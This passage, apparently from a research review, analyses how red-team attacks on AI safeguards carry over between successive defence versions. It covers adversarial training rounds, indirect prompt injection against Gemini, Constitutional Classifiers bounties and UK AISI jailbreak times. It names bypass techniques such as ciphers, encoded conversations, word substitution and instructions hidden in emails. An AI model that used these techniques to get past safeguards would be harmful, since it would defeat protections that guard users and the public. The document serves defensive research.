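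Adapting also lowers the success rate when the old list is still right. On undefended Gemma, Thompson sampling succeeded on the first attempt 49.8% of the time, against 59% for the old list, because it spent some attempts on attacks that were worse. With LlamaGuard, GPT-4o's ranking used about 11,800 tokens (short pieces of text) per request, while better ordering saved only about 2,600 tokens on the attacks themselves. Around 90% of the ranking tokens came from a cache, which usually makes them cheaper, so whether the method saves money depends on prices.

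The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because there were only 100 requests and Thompson sampling's results depend on their order. Over five orders with LlamaGuard, Thompson sampling's success within five attempts varied by 7 points, slightly more than its average lead over the old list. Judgement with feedback varied by only 1 point, so its lead is much more convincing.

### Starting without a history

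A new attack library or a new kind of target may have no past results, so the researchers repeated the test without past results on the three models with no added defence. Sorting by past success then gave a random order. The table shows success within five attempts with and without past results.

| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past success, or random order without it | 99% → 83% | 90% → 74% | 77% → 19% |
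| Model judgement | 99% → 96% | 90% → 82% | 79% → 55% |
| Thompson sampling | 99% → 96% | 87% → 80% | 77.6% → 64% |
| Judgement with feedback | 99% → 97% | 90% → 82% | 79.8% → 61% |

On GPT-5.2, removing the history lowered the fixed list's result by 58 points but Thompson sampling's by only about 14. On first attempts the gap was smaller still, at 40% without history and 43.2% with it. A hundred requests were enough for the program to learn most of what it would have learned from the earlier tests.

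The experiments did not include a test with LlamaGuard and no history. The old list clearly did poorly against LlamaGuard, but nobody knows whether it was worse than having no list. If it was, a red team facing a big redesign should discard its rankings. Otherwise, it should keep them but give them little weight. The test would take little extra work because it would need no new attacks or targets.

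### Carrying priorities into the next stage

The results support keeping the old ranking of attacks as a starting point, giving it only as much weight as a handful of attempts, and trying a wide range of known attacks soon after the defence changes. Chang and colleagues found that the best template changed even between models that differed only by chance, and a new detector seems to change the ranking at least as much.

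Feedback has to come from the new defence or something close to it, so a team can't use this method to rank attacks on a filter that exists only as a plan. It could, however, run the same program on a prototype. GPT-4o can judge attacks without access to the defence. With LlamaGuard, its judgement raised success from 19% to 28% before the program had learned anything from the target, apparently because a description of how an attack works contains information that its past success rate doesn't. A current model might well do better. GPT-4o also received no description of the defence, and adding one would be an easy improvement to test.

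The researchers' programs used only attacks already in the library and did not invent or rewrite any. A person who studied the detector might find an attack better than all 30, so 34.6% is not an upper limit on what an attacker could do to GPT-5.2 guarded by LlamaGuard. The experiments tested existing defences rather than a developer's next version, and compared them on only one target model. How well a ranking holds from one real product version to the next is still unknown, and probably depends on the change.

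The scheduling study also doesn't include any repairs to the defence. A developer would train on the successful attacks or patch the filter, and the list would go out of date again.

### Twenty rounds on a reading task

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports the longest early experiment on alternating attack and repair, though its task was unrelated to safety. The researchers paid online workers to write sentences about ten short passages, and a model had to decide whether each sentence followed from its passage. Workers earned a bonus when they fooled the model. After each round, the researchers retrained the model on all the sentences collected so far and gave the workers the new version.

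The experiment ran for 20 rounds, with 550 sentences in each. For comparison, one group of workers attacked a model that never changed, and another wrote sentences without seeing any model. The test set was a separate collection of nearly 1,000 examples, written mostly by specialists who were not trying to fool a particular model.

After 20 rounds, the model trained on continually updated attacks made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. Over the first four rounds, however, the model trained on ordinary sentences was better. Earlier studies ran only one to three rounds, and a team that stopped that early could have concluded that the attacks were not worth paying about twice as much per example.

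Updating the target model seems to have mattered because it forced the workers to change their attacks. They fooled the unchanging model about as often at the end as at the beginning, so they had little reason to try anything new. Their success rate fell against the updated model, and their sentences became more varied and complex.

On two outside test sets with different passages, the model did about as well after the 20 rounds as it had before them. On the ten passages used in the rounds, it reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. Repeated rounds improved the model on the material they covered, which is more encouraging for a red team that knows what it must protect than for one that has to protect against everything.

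### Three rounds on an injury filter

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to a safety filter. A language model continued short stories, and the filter had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. Injury stood in for a catastrophe, which a system has to avoid every time, not just on average.

Contractors first looked for failures by hand, and the researchers retrained the filter on about 1,500 of them. In the next round, a program paraphrased the failures to produce 12,500 more examples. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, which added about 4,900 more.

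The main measure was how long contractors took to find a failure. With the tool, they needed an average of 13 minutes for the original filter and 26 minutes for the final one. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes, a 2.2-fold slowdown (95% interval 1.5 to 3.5). The tool therefore offset most of the delay added by three rounds of repair, since contractors with it could break the final filter almost as quickly as contractors without it could break the original.

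The researchers also tried the attacks that worked on each version of the filter against the other versions. The final filter caught most of the attacks found on earlier versions, which gives some support to the retention assumption. Attacks found on the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so these late failures had been there from the start. The contractors had not found them because easier ones were available. In principle, a red team rewarded for looking past the easy failures could have found them in the first version.

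Repair made no measurable difference on random story continuations, which nobody had written to fool the filter. The original and final filters each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. Misses were so rare that even a sample of 100,000 continuations left very few to compare.

Four months later, Ziegler was much less positive about the results. His *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) describes how a colleague used the tool to find, in about 40 minutes, a graphic injury that the final filter rated as almost certainly harmless. Contractors had mostly submitted borderline cases, so the filter had never trained on the worst failures. The 26-minute average also measured how long it took to find a borderline case, rather than the kind of failure people were worried about.

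Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the filter learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. The team updated the filter only once while contractors were using the final tool, and many of them had found a simple trick and repeated it. He thought the team should have retrained far more often, on smaller batches, to block each trick sooner and push the contractors to try something else. He did not test this, but it is consistent with what happened to Wallace and colleagues' workers when their target stopped changing.

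### Four rounds between two language models

Human attackers are slow and expensive, so in *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) replaced them with a language model. In each round, the attacking model wrote new prompts based on its earlier successes, and an automated judge scored the target model's answers. The researchers then trained the attacker on the prompts that had worked and the target on its own best answers. Humans wrote only the starting prompts, about 2,400 in total, of which 1,700 were for training.

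The table shows how often the judge found the target's answers unsafe. The first test set came from the same collection as the starting prompts, and Anthropic had assembled the second for other purposes.

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar test set | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Outside test set | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
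| The attacker's new prompts | not measured | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

After two rounds, both fixed test sets suggested a large improvement, yet the attacker's newest prompts worked slightly more often than in the round before. The target began to gain an advantage over the attacker only in the third and fourth rounds. A developer looking only at the fixed tests would have been too optimistic after the second round, when it might have decided to stop.

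The judge also overstated the improvement. Unsafe answers on the familiar test set fell by 85% according to the judge's labels, but by only 54% according to human raters, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The same judge had selected the training examples, so the target may have partly learned to produce answers that the judge would label safe.

Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the attacker no longer found enough failures to train on. They did not take this as proof of safety, and suggested bringing in other attack methods or people. The target was still somewhat less safe than Llama 2-Chat, which more than 350 people had tested over several months. This suggests that an automated attacker can do much of the early work cheaply, and that a good time to bring in human testers is when it stops finding enough failures.

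The experiment also gives a small example of an attack ranking that did not last. In the first round, an outside method for generating attacks produced more failures than MART's own attacker, but it lost most of its effect after a single round of repair. Its prompts had an odd, ungrammatical form that the target could easily learn to recognise.

*ARES* (2026) describes a more recent experiment with a system that finds failures and then repairs both the model and the automated judge used to train it. The system's discovery rate fell from 63.5% on the original model to 4.3% in a second round after one repair, which shows how quickly a single method can become less productive. The remaining failures tended to involve more complex reasoning or requests where people might disagree about what counts as harmful. The researchers warn that training a model to avoid these failures usually makes it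 refuse too much. The steep fall is good evidence that the repair worked on the kinds of failure the system looks for, but it provides little evidence about other kinds.

### Old and new attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind has run attacks against successive versions of Gemini since early 2024, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* directly compares old and new attacks. The simulated attacker hides instructions in an email or calendar invitation, hoping Gemini will read them and send the attacker a user's private data.

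The team used successful attacks to train Gemini 2.5 to ignore such instructions. It then reran 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 and used three automated methods to develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5. For the new attacks, the table gives the success rate of the best attack each method found.

| Test | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts, developed against Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 18% |
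| Fresh attacks by email, average of three methods | 80% | 33% |
| Fresh attacks by email, best method | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Fresh attacks by calendar, average of three methods | 98% | 51% |
| Fresh attacks by calendar, best method | 100% | 94.6% |

The old prompts made Gemini 2.5 look far safer than it was, and the researchers say they would have drawn the wrong conclusion without fresh attacks. The 18% and 94.6% figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is an average over many prompts and the second is the best result in one scenario. But an attacker can choose the best attack, so the 94.6% figure is closer to what a defender needs to know.

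The training did help. In the calendar test, one method fell from 98.6% success to zero, and in the email test even the best method lost almost half its success. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain some of the difference between the two results. The best calendar attack needed 2,160 queries on Gemini 2.5, compared with 4,320 on Gemini 2.0. A team that reported only the average of its three methods would have seen the success rate fall by roughly half and missed that one method still worked nearly every time.

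Rebuilding an attack for a specific defence does not always make it stronger. Before training Gemini 2.5, the team put eight other defences around Gemini 2.0 and tested each with the three methods, using both attacks built for the undefended model and attacks rebuilt for the defence. The rebuilt attacks did as well or better in 16 of the 24 combinations. The old attacks did better in the other eight, probably because the defence gave the automated search a confusing signal without actually being robust. Running both kinds is therefore sensible, and reusing the old attacks takes very little effort.

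Adding a defence outside the model made a larger difference than training the model had. One of the eight defences was an instruction, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. With it in place, the best calendar attack succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The researchers caution that such an instruction could block sharing that the user wants, and that it may have worked because the test was simple. All these figures are for the model without the further safeguards in Google's products.

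Other work is consistent with this. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attackers can defeat many defences that had passed fixed tests. In *STACK*, McKenzie and colleagues found that a series of filters can fail when someone attacks them one layer at a time.

Google's researchers found that some versions of Gemini that followed instructions better were easier to attack, and they did not find that greater capability alone made the model robust. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that a minor update nearly halved the success rate of an automated attack in the harm category that had looked most serious, from 10.17% to 5.49%, but weakened resistance to persuasion. An overall score could hide both changes, so a team needs to run fresh attacks on each version and measure results separately for each kind of harm.

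A team may not have to create attacks from scratch for every version of a defence. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes an attacking model, trained against GPT-5.6-Terra, that also worked on six models not used in its training. If the attacking model does only moderately well on a new target, the team can continue training it against that target.

### Training attacker and defender together

If long gaps between updates let attackers repeat themselves, the natural remedy is to remove the gaps. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained one model as both attacker and defender. It rewrote a request as an attack, responded to it as the defender, and learned from both results immediately. The defender was also penalised for refusing harmless requests, so it couldn't win by refusing everything.

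Part of the appeal is a theorem that a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely. The theorem treats the exchange as a zero-sum game, in which the defender's gain is the attacker's loss, and gives a plain refusal a score of zero. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. If some prompt drew an answer scored below zero, the attacker would gain by using it and the defender would gain by refusing it, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

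The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because "safely" means safely according to the automated judge, and the results of MART show that such a judge can overrate safety. Training may also never reach the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching it exactly is hard in practice, and present the theorem as the reason for training both sides rather than as a description of the finished model.

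In their experiments on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, attacks against a changing defender were 17.8% more varied than attacks against a fixed one. Against a fixed defender, the attacker settled on a few themes, much as Ziegler's contractors had. In models that had already had ordinary safety training, joint training cut attack success across 14 safety benchmarks by up to 95%, which is the best case rather than the average. Most benchmarks are fixed tests, and the Gemini results give reason to expect a smaller reduction against an attacker who studies the finished model.

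Researchers disagree about whether one model should play both attacker and defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues for two separate models, because shared parameters can mix up the two goals. For example, an attacker that shares parameters with a cautious defender may start refusing to write attacks. The paper also disputes that the game is zero-sum, since the two sides' aims differ but are not exactly opposed. If that is right, the safety theorem doesn't apply as it stands, though joint training could still work well.

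Joint training changes what counts as a stage, because the defence has no fixed version until training ends. Human red-teamers can test only the finished model or copies saved during training. Their time is probably best spent on attacks that the attacking model never tries, such as those in a form its instructions don't allow.

### Successful attacks that teach little

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a case where it would have been a mistake to give the repair work to the red team that broke the system most often. They attacked a small model, Qwen3-4B, with two automated methods for producing prompt injections, and trained a separate copy of the model on each method's successful attacks. Then they attacked both copies in three ways that neither had seen.

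| Source of training attacks | Success while collecting attacks | Success of the strongest unseen attack after training |
|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 27.5% |
| PISmith | 68.75% | 47.5% |

The method with twice the success rate produced the weaker defence. He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition. Once an attacking model finds a strategy that works, it can keep earning rewards by rewording that strategy, and thousands of rewordings may teach the target to resist only one strategy. This is one comparison on one small model, and the two methods differ in other ways, so repetition may not be the whole explanation. Still, the result shows that attack success rate can be a bad measure of how useful a red team is for repair.

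Both methods already encouraged some variety in their attacks, but only in the wording. An attacker can achieve that by changing a few sentences or adding irrelevant text. The 17.8% gain in variety that Liu and colleagues report may reflect such changes, because they measured variety by how similar the texts were. Discovery rate has a similar problem, since a count of unique flaws depends on what makes two flaws different. A team that counts by wording may report hundreds of flaws that one repair would fix.

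He and colleagues instead reward their attacking model when a success doesn't fit any combination of strategies it has already used. They then train the target on the results, with an extra step that teaches it to continue the user's task rather than stop at the first suspicious sentence. Attackers that could repeatedly query the finished model and revise their attempts had success rates of 0% to 10% across three models on a standard set of tasks. The models remained about as useful as before.

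A human red team could apply the same rule if its manager paid the full reward for the first flaw in an attack class and much less for each later one. Wallace and colleagues' bonus and the contractors' instructions in the injury project treated every success equally, and in both cases people repeated the same kinds of attack until the target changed.

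## Records of defences attacked version after version

Laboratory researchers can choose when a target changes and keep most other conditions fixed, which developers of real products can seldom do. The fullest public record of repeated attacks on a real defence is that of Constitutional Classifiers. Hundreds of people have attacked it across six successive versions.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic turned to filters after trying a simpler fix, which was to train a model on attacks that red-teamers had found. The improvement did not reliably extend to other settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

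| Version | Model it guarded | Published effort | Questions | Top reward | Attacks that answered every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | over 3,000 hours | 10 | $15,000 | 0 |
| Public demo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 3,700 hours | 8 | $20,000 | 4, one of them universal |
| Separate filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 queries | 8 | at least $25,000 | 4 |
| Exchange filter | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 queries | 8 | at least $25,000 | 1 |
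| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 queries | 8, four of them new | $35,000 | 0 |
| Final version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 queries in 1,736 hours | 8 | $35,000 | 0 |

### The prototype and the public demo

For the prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Over two months, 183 of them took an active part. They knew how the system was built and had to find one strategy that would get Claude to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. Participants sent in 113 reports, none of which showed a strategy that worked on all ten questions.

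The count of zero depends on the standard used. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions, which is close to the threshold Anthropic later set for a high-risk flaw (more than five of eight). Under a stricter standard that required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report contained answers to more than five.

Many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the grading. Participants reworded a question until it was harmless, or got the model to give very long answers that happened to mention many of the points on the grading scheme. Sharma and colleagues judged such answers much less useful than those of an unguarded model, and concluded that their own evaluation had been the weakest component. Participants therefore spent some of the 3,000 hours testing the grader more than the filters.

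One report did seem to answer every question. The researchers traced it to a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the output filter had flagged the answer, and they did not count the report. Excluding it makes sense when measuring the filter, but a manager deciding on release should count it, because a real attacker wouldn't care which part had failed.

The prototype was also far too strict to sell, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The final version flagged about one request in 2,000.

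In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demo with eight questions about chemical weapons for a week. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the system. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

All four successes in the seven-day demo came in the last two days, so a five-day demo would have reported none. If each success had been equally likely to come on any day, the chance of this would have been less than 1%. Participants probably needed several days to learn how the filters behaved, and Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day. The rate of discovery seems to have risen during the week, so a short test that finds nothing is weaker evidence than the number of hours spent on it suggests.

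In some respects, attacking the demo was easier than attacking a live service. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try following the answer to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though on a live service it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them.

### What finding nothing can rule out

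In the exponential search model, with a discovery rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding nothing in T hours is exp(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. Finding nothing in T hours therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above

3/T.

For the prototype, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak rules out a rate higher than one per 1,000 hours. The number of hours is uncertain because Sharma and colleagues estimated it from activity logs, calibrated against the hours that 69 participants reported. Their average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Using that average, the limit becomes one per 1,600 hours.

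The true rate could be anywhere below this upper limit. In the demo, participants found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the prototype had been as weak as the demo, 3,000 hours of testing would still have found no universal jailbreak 44% of the time. The two results therefore give no good reason to think the prototype was stronger, even though only the demo participants found a universal jailbreak.

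The limit also applies only to an average hour of work by this group. Suppose that one person in 200 could break the prototype in 40 hours on average, and nobody else could break it. If 183 participants worked about 16 hours each, they would find nothing 74% of the time. A developer could then report thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak, even though a skilled attacker would need only about 40 hours to find one.

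Counting people instead of hours makes the limit easier to interpret. If none of 183 people succeeds, the share of similar people who would succeed with similar effort could still be as high as 1.6%. At that rate, about 160 of 10,000 such attackers would succeed. A popular product may attract that many, so its developer needs to estimate how many people will attack it as well as how hard each will find it to succeed.

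The cascade held against the bounty participants but not against outside experts. These results are compatible because the participants' failures are evidence only about people like them. A developer has to pay experts to learn how often experts succeed, and testing a small group leaves that rate uncertain. If 20 experts all fail, the chance that the next one succeeds could still be about 14%.

### Twenty-one flaws in four designs

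For the four later designs, Cunningham and colleagues use the number of high-risk flaws per query as their main measure. If flaws are independent and occur at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which can be used to calculate the uncertainty in each rate. The exchange filter had two flaws in 226,000 queries. The lower limit for its rate is 0.24 expected flaws in that many queries, at which two or more flaws would have a 2.5% chance of appearing. The upper limit is 7.22, at which two or fewer would have a 2.5% chance.

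| Version | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange filter | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final version | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The interval for the exchange filter covers almost all of the interval for the separate filters. Overlap does not prove the two rates are equal, but the direct comparison of 13 flaws with 2 was also inconclusive. The final version has the lowest rate, but its interval is very wide because one more flaw would have doubled the rate.

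The last three designs all judge the answer together with the question, and together they had 8 flaws in 993,000 queries. If they were as weak as the separate filters, a split at least as favourable as 13 to 8 would occur about 4.5% of the time. The data therefore support judging the answer with the question somewhat more strongly than they support any one of the three designs. The evidence is still modest, because the designs were grouped after the results were known and the campaigns differed in other ways.

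A clear answer from counts alone would take far more work. If the true rates were 18.7 and 8.8 per million, a developer would need about 2.2 million queries on each design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the final campaign's pace of about 114 queries an hour, that would take about 19,000 hours per design. Flaws also tend to cluster when one person reuses a method, which would raise the number of queries needed. A developer that replaces its filters every few months will not collect that much data, so it has to judge a new version mainly by its design and by the kinds of attack that still work.

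Discovery times are a poor substitute because the minimum depends partly on how many flaws a version has. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the final version had the longest minimum discovery time, at 30 hours, but it had only one flaw, so the minimum was also the average. If discovery times follow the exponential pattern of the search models, the fastest of five discoveries will on average take a fifth as long as a single one, even when every flaw is equally hard to find. If the final version's minimum was the longest, one of the exchange filter's two flaws must also have taken less than 30 hours to find, although the reported figure is the 100 hours taken to find the other.

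### Changes in the model, the questions and the rewards

When Anthropic replaced a filter, it usually changed something else as well. Cunningham and colleagues discount the change of model between the separate filters and the exchange filter because robustness had depended mostly on the filters in earlier tests. Those tests replayed a sample of the prototype's red-team queries against different combinations of defences. The queries succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training, 14% with safety training, 2% with an input filter added and 0.5% with both filters. If the change of model did matter, it may have made the exchange filter look worse, since a more capable model can follow more elaborately disguised requests.

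A bigger problem is that Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions before testing the cascade. In the prototype exercise, participants got a good answer to the easiest question in more than 30 reports and to the hardest in only four. An attack has to get answers to six of the eight questions to count as a high-risk flaw, so a few harder questions would be enough to reduce the count even if the filters had not improved.

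At the same time, Anthropic began paying more for attacks that got answers to every question and less for those that got answers to only some. This made sense if the aim was to find universal jailbreaks, but it gave participants less reason to report an attack that got six or seven answers, which would still have counted as a high-risk flaw. Other changes probably raised the count. Participants received sample questions with their marking schemes, and Cunningham and colleagues found that this improved the reports.

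Nobody can tell from the published figures whether these changes cancel out. A red team could find out with fairly little effort by keeping some questions the same in every campaign and reporting those results separately. It could also have a few participants attack the old version under the new rules. If they found flaws at the old rate, the rules would probably not explain the improvement.

### How findings changed the next version

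Anthropic describes several repairs, of very different sizes, that it made after US and British government testers reported their findings. The testers found that prompt injection could get text past early filters, and Anthropic patched the weakness. They also disguised requests with ciphers, after which Anthropic improved the filters' general ability to recognise encoded content.

The universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations led to the largest change, the rebuilt architecture. Anthropic does not name the new design, but it was probably the exchange filter, which deals with the same kind of weakness. A patch would have been quicker, but the testers could presumably have found another way through, because the gap was between components that were each working as intended.

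In the cascade that followed, the small first filter passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. Cunningham and colleagues could set the first filter to flag traffic very readily, because a false alarm there led to a second check rather than a refusal. The cascade also gave attackers a new target, since anything the small filter missed would never reach the large one.

The researchers used past attacks to help choose the design of the final version. They had kept about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used to train a filter. They replayed these against several candidates, including a "probe", a detector that reads the model's internal activations and needs very little compute. The best probe let about 1.4% of the attacks through. It also tended to miss different attacks than an ordinary filter did, so the two together worked better than two ordinary filters.

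Other developers could copy this use of old findings. A company that trains its next filter on everything its red team has produced has no unused attacks left for comparing designs fairly. Setting aside all the attacks by some people, rather than a random selection, also prevents a filter from scoring well merely because it has learned one person's habits. As is usual with old attacks, the replayed ones were not designed to fool the new defence, in this case a probe, so Anthropic followed the replay with the 1,736 hours of new human testing.

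### Findings that could have come a version earlier

Before building the exchange filter, Anthropic's researchers already knew about the weakness it was meant to address. Sharma and colleagues trained the prototype's input filter to block attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unintelligible without the question. They had therefore foreseen that the output filter alone could not deal with such answers.

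A red team could have tested that reliance by having one group attack the output filter alone with disguised answers while another looked for ways to hide the set-up from the input filter. If both had succeeded, the team would have had good reason to expect the combined attack to work. In the exercise itself, participants had easier ways to earn money, such as exploiting the grader. The prototype's strictness may also have hidden the weakness, since a filter that refuses 44% of ordinary traffic will stop many clumsy attempts that a usable version would let through.

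By the end of the demo, public evidence showed that successful participants had used ciphers to get past the output filter and had replaced dangerous words with harmless ones. Both methods belong to the broad type that Cunningham and colleagues later described as a systematic weakness of the separate filters.

A red team could also have tested the replacement while the separate filters were still in service, by running the existing input filter on whole exchanges and attacking that. Cunningham and colleagues found that their ordinary input filter worked well as an exchange filter without any special training. Three of the prototype's researchers had already contributed to a 2024 paper that proposed the idea as a "transcript-classifier approach".

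In early 2025 a manager could not have known that the developers would choose the exchange filter, because they could have fixed the gap in other ways, such as training the output filter on more disguises. But the test would probably have been worth trying even with carry-over of a half or less, since it would have needed only a few dozen hours and no new component.

The software fault in the prototype is another case where the same kind of flaw recurred after a specific flaw could be fixed. Cunningham and colleagues report finding infrastructure bugs that acted as jailbreaks during later development and testing. A standard check that the system stops when a filter triggers a stop would be useful for every version, whatever the filter's design.

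Some findings had to wait for the final version. Its probe reads the activations of Sonnet 4.5, so nobody could attack that combination before both existed. The researchers got partial evidence by training a probe on the older Sonnet 4. This showed that the approach worked, though an attack that beat one probe might not have beaten the other.

### Discovery times at UK AISI

Discovery times from bounties leave out everyone who failed. UK AISI's times for its own experts avoid this problem because the institute has broken every system it has tested.

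For requests about biological misuse, the time an expert needed to break the defences rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours, partly because the second developer had blocked publicly known attacks. Once someone publishes the seven-hour attack, the next expert may need only minutes, even though the defence is no weaker.

Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gives two further comparisons. Each discovery time is a single observation, so some of the gap could be luck. If two systems were equally hard to break and discovery times were exponentially distributed, the second would take at least r times as long as the first with probability 1/(1 + r). The last column gives this probability.

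| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Chance of such a gap between equally hard systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 2% |
| One model, other harms compared with biological misuse | 10 minutes | about 5 hours | about 3% |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | about 5 hours | about 9% |

The large gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, but a rise from five hours to seven is only weak evidence that the later system is harder to break. If two systems were equally hard to break, a rise of that size would occur about 40% of the time.

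A single discovery time for a whole product is of little use, because discovery times differ nearly as much between harms on one model as between the two generations. The extra monitoring that developers have built for biological misuse often covers nothing else. UK AISI found that coverage can be patchy even within one kind of misuse, with models answering some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

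If a red team can break through in a category within 10 minutes, more testing there will add little until the developer decides to protect it, except to check which requests need no attack at all. Most long campaigns should target the well-defended category, because easy attacks no longer work there and the team can learn how the special defences fail.

### How testers' skill and tools affect the result

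Discovery time depends on the tester's skill as well as the strength of the defence, and Davies calls it a "pretty rough metric". UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. Its own experts also keep improving, and Davies says his team has come up with more sophisticated methods each time defenders have made progress.

Tools can change the result as much as experience does. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four of the institute's experts questioning a chatbot about a biological weapon. When it refused to answer, they used a custom program to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually complied. An expert can clearly achieve more in an hour with such a program than by typing prompts by hand.

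*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from a non-profit that researches AI security, reports how much attackers' skill affects results. FAR.AI used published techniques to build 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and ran them against each of four leading models. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the random attacks produced 18 universal jailbreaks and the expert-guided ones produced 231, about 26 times as many per attack. On Grok 4.5 the figures were 63 and 385, a 12-fold difference per attack. A red team that switched from random search to expert guidance between two versions of a defence could easily conclude, wrongly, that the defence had become much weaker.

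Similar discovery times from one year to the next do not show that defences have stopped improving. In spring 2026, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, compared with seven hours the year before. But the two tests targeted different harms, and the testers may have had better tools in 2026. If a team becomes twice as fast while a defence becomes twice as hard to break, the discovery time will not change.

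A red team can separate changes in the defence from improvements in attack methods by keeping an old version as a reference. If today's testers break last year's system in one hour instead of seven, their methods have become about seven times as fast on that system, and they can allow for this when they time themselves on the new one. The comparison works only if the testers don't simply reuse last year's attack, so people who never worked on the old version are the best choice.

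### Conflicting results from 2026

OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the GPT-5.5 finding, but The Decoder reports that UK AISI could not verify the final fix. The six hours UK AISI took to break the safeguards were therefore measured on a version that users may never have had, and cannot show how hard the released product is to break. A developer that wants that figure has to reserve time for a retest after the final fix.

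OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a larger effort for the next release. OpenAI's automatic searches for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one older graphics chip. When testers report a universal jailbreak, the company reproduces it, fixes the weakness and tests again. Even so, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to a summary of the card by Penligent, a security company. OpenAI fixed the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

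FAR.AI tested the same family's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same month and found no universal jailbreak in any of the domains it tested, including cybersecurity. It also found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's repairs may explain part of the difference, but FAR.AI used only a basic set of published techniques, while UK AISI's experts designed attacks for the specific system they were testing. FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard, and passing it does not mean a model is secure.

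FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on the other two models and puts the cost there above $14,200. If $14,200 is what the unsuccessful search cost, the average cost of a success could be lower, because the search may have been unlucky. As with hours, the 95% lower limit on the average is a third of the amount spent, or about $4,700. That is still 17 times the figure for Gemini, so the ranking holds, but this limit applies only to the method FAR.AI used.

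Testers and developers can also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Anthropic explains that when Fable 5's filters detect a cyber request, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tester may then receive an answer and believe that the filters failed. SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. For a defence of this kind, a red team needs to record which model answered and agree with the developer beforehand on how much detail counts as harmful.

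For GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new attacks with its latest automated attackers. Running the latest attackers against the previous model too would show how much of any change in the success rate came from the defence.

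## Staged testing in cryptography, defence procurement and software

Public records of attacks on AI safeguards go back only a few years, but cryptographers, weapons buyers and software engineers have spent decades deciding how much to test before a design is final. Some of their early tests predicted a design's later strength well, but they also found some serious flaws only very late.

### Ciphers with fewer rounds

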